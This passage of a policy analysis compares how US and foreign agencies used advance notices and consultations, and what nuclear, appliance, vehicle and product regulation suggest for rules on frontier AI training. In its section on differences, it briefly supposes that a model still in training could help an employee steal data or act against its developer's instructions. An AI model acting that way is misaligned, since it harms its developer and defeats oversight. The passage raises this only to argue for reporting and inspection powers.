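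More than 200 comments arrived by the extended deadline of January 10, 2019. Many companies and universities warned that AI methods were already available in published papers and free software, so broad controls would hurt American research while doing little to keep the methods from anyone. They wanted narrow definitions and controls shared with allies. The statute supported their case because it required officials to consider foreign progress, the effect on domestic research and whether a control would work.

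The AI control that followed in January 2020 was narrow. It covered software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data, and only if the software had several listed features, such as a graphical interface for marking examples of the object. Exporters needed a license to send it to any country except Canada. BIS later controlled a few dozen other specific items as emerging technologies, many of them after agreement with other governments. In 2021 it published a second advance notice, which covered only one of the 14 categories, brain-computer interfaces.

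A 2021 staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticized the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, for failing to carry out its duties under the act. BIS could reply that commenters had given it good reasons to avoid broad controls, and that a license requirement for "neural networks" would have been unworkable. Both the criticism and this reply may be right, since the comments justified narrow controls but don't account for how long BIS took to choose them.

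The notice and the narrow 2020 rule also did not settle whether the government would regulate AI further. In October 2022, BIS imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips through an interim final rule. It had asked about AI chips four years earlier, but by 2022 officials were more worried about China's military use of them.

### The FTC's 95 questions

In August 2022 the FTC published an advance notice on "commercial surveillance", its term for the business of collecting and profiting from information about people. The commission approved it three to two. The notice contained 95 questions on subjects including data security, children, targeted advertising, errors in automated decisions and discrimination by algorithms.

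The commission received more than 11,000 comments but had published no proposed rule by the time its chair, Lina Khan, left in January 2025, and none appears to have followed. The two dissenting commissioners had argued that Congress should make decisions this large. A House committee had just approved a national privacy bill at the time, but it never became law.

The FTC's special rulemaking procedure, which requires it to show that a practice is prevalent, made a rule on such a broad subject hard to finish. The commission would have had to choose a few of the many practices it had asked about, document each one and defend the rule in court before the next change of administration.

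Two narrower notices from the same period led to final rules under the same statute. The FTC asked about scammers who impersonate businesses and government agencies in December 2021 and published a final rule in March 2024. It asked about fake reviews in November 2022 and published a final rule on them in August 2024. The commission had already brought many cases over this kind of conduct, and few people wanted to defend it in public. A notice limited to reports on frontier training would be about as narrow as these two, but it would face better-funded opposition.

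### The EPA's postponed decision

EPA's July 2008 notice on greenhouse gases is the clearest case of an agency asking the public questions to avoid making a decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had told the agency to decide whether these gases from new cars endanger the public, or to give a proper reason for not deciding. By December 2007, EPA staff had drafted a finding that they do and emailed it to the White House budget office, where officials declined to open the message.

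EPA published an advance notice instead. Its administrator, Stephen Johnson, wrote in the preface that the Clean Air Act was ill-suited to regulating greenhouse gases, and the agency printed other departments' objections alongside its staff's analysis. The 120-day comment period ended in late November, after the presidential election, so the decision passed to the next administration. States had asked the D.C. Circuit that spring to order EPA to answer sooner, and the court had refused.

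But Johnson's notice also put the staff's scientific and legal work on the public record. The Obama administration proposed the endangerment finding in April 2009, nine months after the notice, and made it final that December. Officials updated the technical document published with the notice and used the comments on it. When people complained that 60 days was too short to comment on the proposal, EPA pointed out that they had already been given 120 days to review a very similar document. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and it remained the basis for federal climate rules until the second Trump administration moved to rescind it.

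A notice meant to postpone a rule can therefore speed up a later one, but only if it contains work worth reusing. EPA published hundreds of pages of analysis, whereas an AI agency that published ten open questions and filed the answers without analyzing them would leave its successors very little to use.

### An FCC question without clear authority

A consultation cannot lead to a rule that the agency lacks the power to make, even if there is political will and the answers are good. The FCC had this problem with its September 2025 inquiry, which the first section gave as an example of vague questioning.

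Nearly all of the 64 paragraphs in the FCC's *Build America* (2025) concern permits and fees for laying cable. They are based on section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state and local requirements that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect. *Build America* asks in a single sentence whether state AI laws might have the same effect.

The state attorneys general's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025) objected first to the commission's power. Their argument has three steps:

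1. Telecommunications means carrying information the user has chosen, without changing it. AI systems generate or transform information, so they are an "information service" under the act.
2. The FCC cannot regulate information services, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that where the commission lacks authority to regulate, it also lacks authority to override state law.
3. Congress must speak very clearly before a federal agency can displace state law on this scale, and it has never mentioned AI in this connection.

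They added that section 253 applies only if a law actually or effectively prohibits service, not if it merely might. AI companies are customers of telephone and internet networks, so rules about AI would not normally stop anyone from building a network.

The attorneys general also argued that the question was too vague, because neither the FCC nor the businesses supporting the inquiry had defined AI, which could include forecasting demand for cereal or ranking products in an online shop. They said the FCC's reasoning would even let it stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. That example is far-fetched, because disciplining lawyers does not interfere with telephone service. The FCC could fix the vagueness by defining its terms in a proposal, but it cannot give itself authority.

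According to Broadband Breakfast, the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah signed the objection alongside 21 Democrats. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allied organizations also told the commission that Congress had not given it this power.

The industry's case is strongest when it concerns the networks themselves. Operators use AI to block spam, route calls and find faults. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use section 253 and to look at state laws that restrict AI in network management, fraud prevention or permit processing. It called this proposal targeted because the proposal would not regulate AI models in general. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the effort to remove barriers to broadband.

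A state law requiring a person to approve every automatic rerouting of internet traffic could make a network unusable, so the FCC would have a plausible argument for overriding it. A state law requiring a frontier developer to publish a safety framework has no comparable effect on networks. Even TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that favors overriding intrusive state AI laws, argued that courts would not let the FCC override laws that don't directly affect communications networks.

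### What the December 2025 order changed

In a December 2025 order printed in the Federal Register, President Trump then told the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This goes well beyond the wireline inquiry and could directly affect the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

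FCC Chairman Brendan Carr argued that state-by-state regulation would hurt small companies most, saying in Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Outlines FCC Spectrum, AI, and Broadcast Priorities* (2026) that "you can't ask a startup to hire 50 lawyers just to deploy a product". He had told senators in December 2025 that the commission was "open-minded" about the result. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) reports that Commissioner Anna Gomez, at the same hearing, called the FCC's authority "very dubious" because the Communications Act does not mention AI and there was no comprehensive federal framework to replace state law.

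Carr said the FCC had 90 days, but under the order the 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list was due on March 11, 2026. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in late April that Commerce had not announced it, and the FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since. Nobody can sue over the delay, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

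The FTC had a similar assignment under the same order, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. It had a statute on deceptive practices to work from. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. In it, the commission claims that federal law overrides such a state law to the extent that the state law conflicts with a federal scheme. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds no meaningful argument in the statement for exempting companies from state AI laws. The FTC's claim to override the states was therefore fairly weak, even though it had the better statute.

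The FCC's original inquiry led to a proposed rule about nine months after the notice. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) lists four proposals in its opening summary, and none concerns AI. The main ones would presume that a state or city breaks the law if it takes more than 120 days to process a permit, and would limit fees to roughly the cost of managing the permit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the commission dropped a plan to let its staff decide novel requests to override state law, possibly a sign of caution. The permit proposal was still pending in November, when Neenan's *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (2026) reported that several trade groups wanted even shorter deadlines.

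The FCC asked about permits and AI laws in the same notice, but by the following summer it had developed a detailed proposal only for permits. It had overridden local permit rules for wireless equipment in 2018, and an appeals court had upheld nearly all of that decision. It had no such precedent for AI. Legal authority may not fully explain the difference, because the commission had also asked for far more information about permits: how long approvals took, what cities charged and which projects companies had abandoned. But more detailed questions about AI would not have given the commission the statutory authority it lacked.

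An agency considering a notice on frontier training could avoid this by naming the statute it would rely on and asking commenters whether that statute authorizes the rule. If the answers showed that it had no authority, the agency could report the gap to Congress instead of collecting cost figures for a rule it could not issue.

### Europe's consultation under a fixed deadline

The European Commission faced neither problem in 2025. The AI Act was already law, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models would apply from August 2 regardless of the consultation. The Commission needed to explain who had those duties. It published its preliminary views on April 22, took comments for a month and issued final guidelines on July 18, 87 days after the consultation began.

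| Question | Preliminary view, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as general-purpose? | Those trained with more than 10^22 operations that can generate text or images | Those trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video |
| When does a company that modifies someone else's model become its provider? | When it uses more than a third of 10^22 operations | When it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model |
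| How can providers estimate computation? | From their hardware use or from the model's design | Both methods kept |
| When does the law presume systemic risk? | Above 10^25 operations, as set by the act | Unchanged |

The change in the second row made a large difference to small companies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and a hospital software firm adapts it with another 5 × 10^21. Under the April version, the firm would have exceeded the limit of about 3.3 × 10^21 and taken on a provider's duties for its modification. The July version raised the limit for that model to 10^24, far above what the firm used.

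The Commission kept computation as a rough test but changed the thresholds substantially. Comments probably contributed, though the Commission also had advice from its own scientists and would have heard from companies in other ways. As in the US Treasury's investment consultation, respondents had good reason to discuss details, because they could not remove the duties by objecting to them.

The comparison is too favorable to Europe in one respect. Guidelines explain a law without adding binding duties, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority. The EU's institutions had taken more than three years to agree on the act's duties, which was the harder work.

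### Britain and Australia

In July 2024 the new British government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers said they would consult on a bill, but later talked about a broader one that would take longer. Neither the original bill nor a consultation paper on it appears to have come out. No statute required either, so the government could leave its promise unfulfilled without formally abandoning it.

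In September 2024, Australia's industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The department asked whether the guardrails should also apply to general-purpose models, and which of three legal routes commenters preferred: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would amend them together, or writing a single AI act. Commenters had a month to reply.

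The government changed course over the following year. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended that the government pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI safety institute. Supporters of the guardrails were disappointed, but they knew what the government had decided and why, and could argue that existing laws did not cover the training of general-purpose models.

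### Telling a decision from a delay

People who defend notices that never lead to rules say that part of a notice's purpose is to help the agency decide whether to regulate, and that a consultation is genuine only if the agency might decide not to. If comments show that a rule would cost a great deal and prevent little harm, dropping it early saves everyone money. One can defend Australia's decision and BIS's refusal to control whole fields of AI on these grounds.

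The opposing view is that officials consult to appear active, since a notice lets them tell worried voters that they are acting and tell companies that nothing has changed. This is especially tempting with frontier AI, where companies lose little by waiting and better evidence always seems to be coming soon. Courts rarely stop officials from doing this. EPA's 2008 notice fits this view well.

Nobody can read officials' motives from a notice, but a few things they do are visible and cost more if they are only stalling.

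A stated decision date is the earliest sign that a consultation may lead to a rule. An AI agency could promise to publish, within six months of the comment deadline, either a proposal or its reasons for not making one. The date is a stronger sign if a statute sets it, as in Europe, and a much weaker one if it depends on another agency. The FCC's 90 days were almost useless as a signal because they would begin only after Commerce finished a job that was already late. Even if an agency misses its date, outsiders know when to start asking questions.

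The next sign that a consultation may lead to rules is a published summary of the answers. It is a weaker sign than a date, because an agency can summarize answers indefinitely without deciding anything. The center that asked about AI agent security in 2026 published a summary, which shows at least that staff read and organized the answers. A good summary would also list the questions that nobody answered properly, so that Congress could consider requiring reports on those subjects.

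A withdrawal with reasons is the strongest evidence that an agency has decided not to regulate. For a frontier notice, the agency would need to give a more specific reason than "our priorities have changed." It could say, for example, that developers' records showed that every run above 10^26 operations already had outside testing, and that it would reopen the question if a run lacked it. Companies could then stop preparing for a rule, and critics could check the claim. The FTC never gave commenters on its surveillance notice an equivalent explanation, so they could not tell whether their evidence had failed to persuade the commission or had arrived at the wrong time.

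## Where comparisons with other regulated fields fail

If an AI agency withdrew a notice because developers' records showed a rule was unnecessary, critics would ask how it had checked those records. Agencies in older fields can usually check a good deal themselves by inspecting a plant, buying the product or counting injuries. Anyone who cites those fields as models for AI has to account for how much their consultations depend on such evidence.

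### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under rules that largely suit big plants cooled with ordinary water, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Many newer designs don't fit these rules. In 2019 Congress ordered the commission to write rules for any reactor technology by the end of 2027, and the resulting rules are called Part 53.

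Congress had already required a rule, so the NRC could skip asking whether to have one. From late 2020 its staff released preliminary text a few sections at a time, discussed each batch at public meetings and revised it, without promising a written answer to every comment. Some developers thought the text relied too heavily on numerical estimates of accident risk, so the staff drafted a second, more traditional route to a license. In 2024 the commissioners, who would vote on the rule, told the staff to remove that route before the formal proposal, which came out that October.

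The NRC's commissioners approved the final Part 53 rule in late March 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the rulemaking took nearly six years and included dozens of public meetings and several advisory committee reviews. The rule was still more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

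The NRC can check a design with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the separate failures that would lead to an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and that each of its two backup generators fails to start 2 percent of the time. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of losing all power is:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002

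That is once in 50,000 years. If a flood or some other shared cause also disables both generators 0.2 percent of the time, the chance is about six times as high, or roughly once in 8,000 years.

Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates because plants have recorded equipment failures for decades. The records are thinner for new designs, but the NRC can refuse a permit until the applicant supplies test results. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the safeguards on an AI model. Because people keep inventing ways to defeat safeguards, and a method that gets past one may get past the next, multiplying failure rates from earlier tests could make a model look far safer than it is.

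An AI agency could copy the practice of releasing draft text in batches. It might publish its rule for counting operations, take comments for two weeks, and then publish the reporting form. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a companion proposal that would let applicants rely on earlier government design approvals and testing. An AI agency could similarly let a developer submit results from earlier government tests of its model instead of repeating them.

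The NRC's timetable is a poor guide for AI rulemaking, though. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the older rules, which companies could still use while the NRC wrote it. Kairos Power got a construction permit under those rules in December 2023 for a test reactor cooled with molten salt. Reactors therefore stayed regulated during the six years of drafting. If a federal rule on frontier AI took as long, developers could keep training models in the meantime.

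### Home appliances

The Energy Department sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and water heaters. Although Congress no longer requires an advance notice, the department often publishes a request for information or a preliminary analysis before proposing a standard. Its contractors also interview manufacturers in confidence.

The department depends on the answers much less than an AI agency would, because it can buy the product. Technicians take apart versions of it at several levels of efficiency, list every part and estimate what each one costs to make or buy. Analysts add labor and factory costs, then the markups that manufacturers and shops charge.

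Suppose an efficient refrigerator needs a compressor that costs $12 more than the ordinary one, $8 of extra insulation and $2 of extra labor. With combined markups of 80 percent, the $22 difference adds about $40 to the price. If the refrigerator saves $10 of electricity a year, the buyer recovers the extra cost in four years. A manufacturer that claimed the increase was $100 would have to say which parts the department had missed or underpriced.

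This also lets the department ask about other matters, including whether a standard is the best approach. For its 2009 proposal on water heaters and pool heaters, it considered eight alternatives, including rebates, tax credits and voluntary targets, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Alternatives*. That is many more than the three options Carrigan and Shapiro often found. However, the department has no power to grant tax credits, so some of the eight could serve only as comparisons.

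An AI agency could do something similar with models whose weights are public. It could download one and count the parameters, but it would also need to know how much text the developer had used, which it couldn't determine from the file. A model with one trillion active parameters would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the 10^26 threshold, and 2.4 × 10^26 to train on 40 trillion, which is above it.

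Testing costs are easier to measure. The agency could rent chips, run a set of safety tests on an open model and record the staff hours and chip time. It could publish the figures and ask developers what would differ for their own models. The estimate would be rough, because a closed model may be larger and its developer may use private tests, but developers would have a specific figure to correct. The agency could not test an unreleased model this way because it could not buy or download one.

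### Automated vehicles

Automated driving is the closest of the four fields to frontier AI. In December 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the public 25 questions about systems that drive a car without a human driver. Its advance notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), divides driving into four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognizing what is there, planning a response and controlling the car. The agency asked which of these should have federal standards, how it could tell whether regulation was needed so early, and whether its statute allowed the options it described.

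NHTSA thought a performance standard would be premature, partly because of an earlier failure. In the 1970s it required trucks and buses to stop without locking their wheels, and in much shorter distances than existing models needed. Manufacturers had to design new brakes and install antilock devices. The devices proved unreliable, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. A federal appeals court struck down the requirements in 1978. The agency usually waits for a technology to mature before requiring it. When it proposed to require electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, 29 percent of 2006 models already had it.

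The agency normally buys vehicles and tests them while it develops a standard. In 2020 it could not do this because nobody sold a car with an automated driving system, though 66 companies had permits to test such cars in California with a safety driver. It also warned that no obstacle course could reproduce every situation on a road. Software updates might also give a car quite different abilities a few years after its maker certified it.

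NHTSA moved the deadline for comments from February 1 to April 1, 2021, after the law firm Venable asked for more time (*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period* (2021)). That June, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems. Until then, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it had learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. In 2025, it dropped some kinds of crash from the order because reports of them had seldom led to any follow-up.

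NHTSA has been much slower to develop a driving standard. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary program for autonomous vehicles. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the program would have required participants to report and publish information in return for possible exemptions from existing standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing the comments, its own reevaluation and progress on other work.

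The agency then planned to seek comment again. In the 2026 Unified Agenda, on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory website, it scheduled an advance notice on driving performance for October 2026 and acknowledged that no uniform way to assess it exists. Legal 500's November round-up, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), covers several other NHTSA actions but not this notice, so it may be late. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

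The agency said in the first notice that a standard was premature, and a new administration took over seven weeks later, so it would be unfair to blame the notice for the six years. Officials also have better questions now, because they can turn specific failures into tests. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter in which the agency described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers.

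The agency's newest method for granting exemptions may be more useful to an AI regulator than its 2020 notice. The agency used to set fixed terms for the life of an exempted vehicle. It now issues a separate authorization for where and how the vehicle can operate, which it can change as the software improves or a problem appears. The robotaxi company Zoox received an exemption under this system for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. An AI agency could similarly require more testing as a model's abilities grew, without rewriting its rule. But Zoox needs its exemption because its vehicles would otherwise break federal standards, and no federal standard gives a frontier developer a reason to seek an exemption.

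### Consumer products

From 1981 to 2008, the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally had to publish an advance notice before proposing a safety rule. The notice had to describe the risk, the alternatives and any relevant existing standard. The agency also had to invite people to submit a standard for it to adopt, or to say that they intended to develop a voluntary one.

The commission then had to wait at least 60 days before proposing a rule. Under a former version of the U.S. Code, it had 12 months from the notice to do so, unless it decided that a rule was not reasonably necessary. It could extend that deadline, and sometimes took far longer. For example, it published an advance notice about carbon monoxide from portable generators in December 2006 and proposed a rule in November 2016.

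In 2007 a series of recalls, particularly of toys, caused what the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* calls public alarm. Congress passed the act the next year and made the advance notice optional. The section making this change in U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008) is headed "Expedited rulemaking", so Congress evidently thought the compulsory stage took too long. The recalls explain the act as a whole better than they explain this change.

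The commission can now start with a proposal, though the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* still allows an advance notice. The commission must still show, among other things, that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. In the same act, Congress gave it a faster route for cribs and other nursery products. Congress told it to build on existing voluntary standards, use ordinary notice and comment, and issue rules for at least two kinds of product every six months. Starting from existing standards and working to a fixed timetable probably saved more time than dropping the notice requirement did.

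The commission can check much of what companies tell it. Its staff buy products in shops, test them in the commission's laboratory and collect injury records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency rooms. But these records only help if the public can see them. The commission issued an advance notice on window blind cords, which can strangle children, in January 2015 and a final rule in November 2022. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 2023, partly because the commission had not given people a proper chance to comment on the incident data behind it.

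An AI agency could copy the invitation to submit an existing standard. Developers already publish safety frameworks, and the agency could ask which parts would work as common requirements. It should also ask people who test or study models, not only the largest developers.

### Six differences, and what each one argues for

A handful of companies train frontier models, and no agency has a record of what past federal safety rules cost them. The NRC, by contrast, bills applicants by the hour, so it knows what its own reviews cost. Evidence on AI compliance costs has begun to accumulate, because developers have had to comply with California's law since January 2026. An agency could ask how many staff hours went into the required safety framework and the summaries of internal risk. Given these differences from other regulated fields, a notice on AI should include questions about actual costs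 under state law and separate questions for evaluators and cloud companies.

Frontier models also change while an agency is taking comments. NHTSA's extended comment period lasted about four months. At the faster rate used earlier, the length of task a model can handle could double in that time. This is another reason for a different notice, with questions about rates of change as well as current figures. The final rule could then leave some terms adjustable, as NHTSA's exemptions do. Skipping the consultation would save a few months but would not make the rule last longer.

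AI has little accident history, so officials have to infer most of the severe dangers from tests, which makes it very hard to put a value on a rule. Suppose a household product causes 500 injuries a year at an average cost of $40,000, and a new guard would prevent 60 percent of them. The guard is worth $12 million a year. Now suppose a safety test would prevent an AI disaster costing $100 billion. If the yearly chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, the test is worth $100 million a year, but if the chance is one in 100,000, it is worth only $1 million. The agency could not determine which figure is right from comment letters, even if it received a thousand of them.

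Better evidence would have to come from test results, near misses and independent attempts to defeat safeguards, which is a reason to rely mainly on compulsory reports and government testing rather than a notice. A notice could still help with questions of judgment, such as which test result should make a developer pause.

Vehicle and product standards apply chiefly to things that companies put on the market, but an AI model could cause harm before it is sold. While a company is still training a model or using it only for research, the model could help an employee steal data or act against its developer's instructions. This is a reason to use a different instrument, because an agency needs developers to report their training runs, and perhaps needs a power to inspect, to find out that a run has started.

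Each of the four agencies had a statute to work from. NHTSA asked about the limits of its powers, but nobody doubted that it could regulate cars. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI training, so an advance notice could end as the FCC's question about state AI laws did. An agency would do better to publish a request for information, send the answers to Congress, and issue an advance notice only if Congress gives it the power to make a rule.

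The answers may be dangerous to publish, a problem the NRC has also faced. In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it skipped public comment and ordered nuclear plants to prepare for a stronger attacking force. It later proposed general requirements publicly and finalized them in 2007, but kept details of the assumed force secret. Even without those details, commenters argued over whether plants should have to withstand an attack by aircraft.

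This difference justifies having no public consultation on an unrepaired flaw in a particular model until the developer has fixed it. For most other subjects, it is a reason to write the notice differently, with public questions about policy and a secure channel for evidence.

### Whether every new technology looks like this

Supporters of an ordinary notice can object that other young industries also tend to have few companies, no compliance records and products that change quickly. If those features ruled out an advance notice, agencies could never use one for a new technology, yet officials told Carrigan and Shapiro that early input helps most with new technologies.

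| Feature of frontier training | Advanced reactors | Appliances | Automated vehicles | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, no past compliance costs | Few companies, but long licensing records | No | Dozens of companies in 2020, but no past costs for a driving standard | Rarely |
| Product changes during the comment period | Slowly | Slowly | Yes, through software | Rarely |
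| Agency infers hazards from tests | Largely | No, it measures energy use | Largely in 2020, less since crash reporting began | Rarely, because it has injury records |
| Harm possible before sale | Yes, but only under a permit | Rarely | Yes, in road tests | Rarely |
| No settled agency or statute | No | No | No | No |
| Answers sensitive for security | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |

The objection is right that most of the features, taken singly, appear in at least one of the four fields. Automated vehicles, for example, can also cause harm before they are sold. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, years before anyone could buy such a vehicle. Reactor designers also have to keep some of their security arrangements secret. The only feature found in none of the four fields is the lack of a settled agency and statute, and Congress could change that with one law.

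The objection is weaker when used to defend keeping the ordinary notice unchanged. Automated vehicles share more of these features with frontier AI than appliances or consumer products do, and six years after using the ordinary notice for them, the agency was still looking for a way to measure safe driving. An agency can most easily correct what companies tell it about appliances, which share almost none of these features.

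The table also omits the protections that remain in place while an agency consults. Reactor builders need a license whichever set of rules they use. NHTSA and the CPSC can seek recalls of dangerous products without waiting for a new standard, and an old efficiency standard stays in force until the Energy Department replaces it. A slow consultation is therefore less risky in these fields than it would be in AI, where delays would leave the public relying mostly on a few state laws and a voluntary federal framework. Within three months of the comment deadline, while its questions about a driving standard were still open, NHTSA used its existing power to demand information and ordered companies to report crashes.
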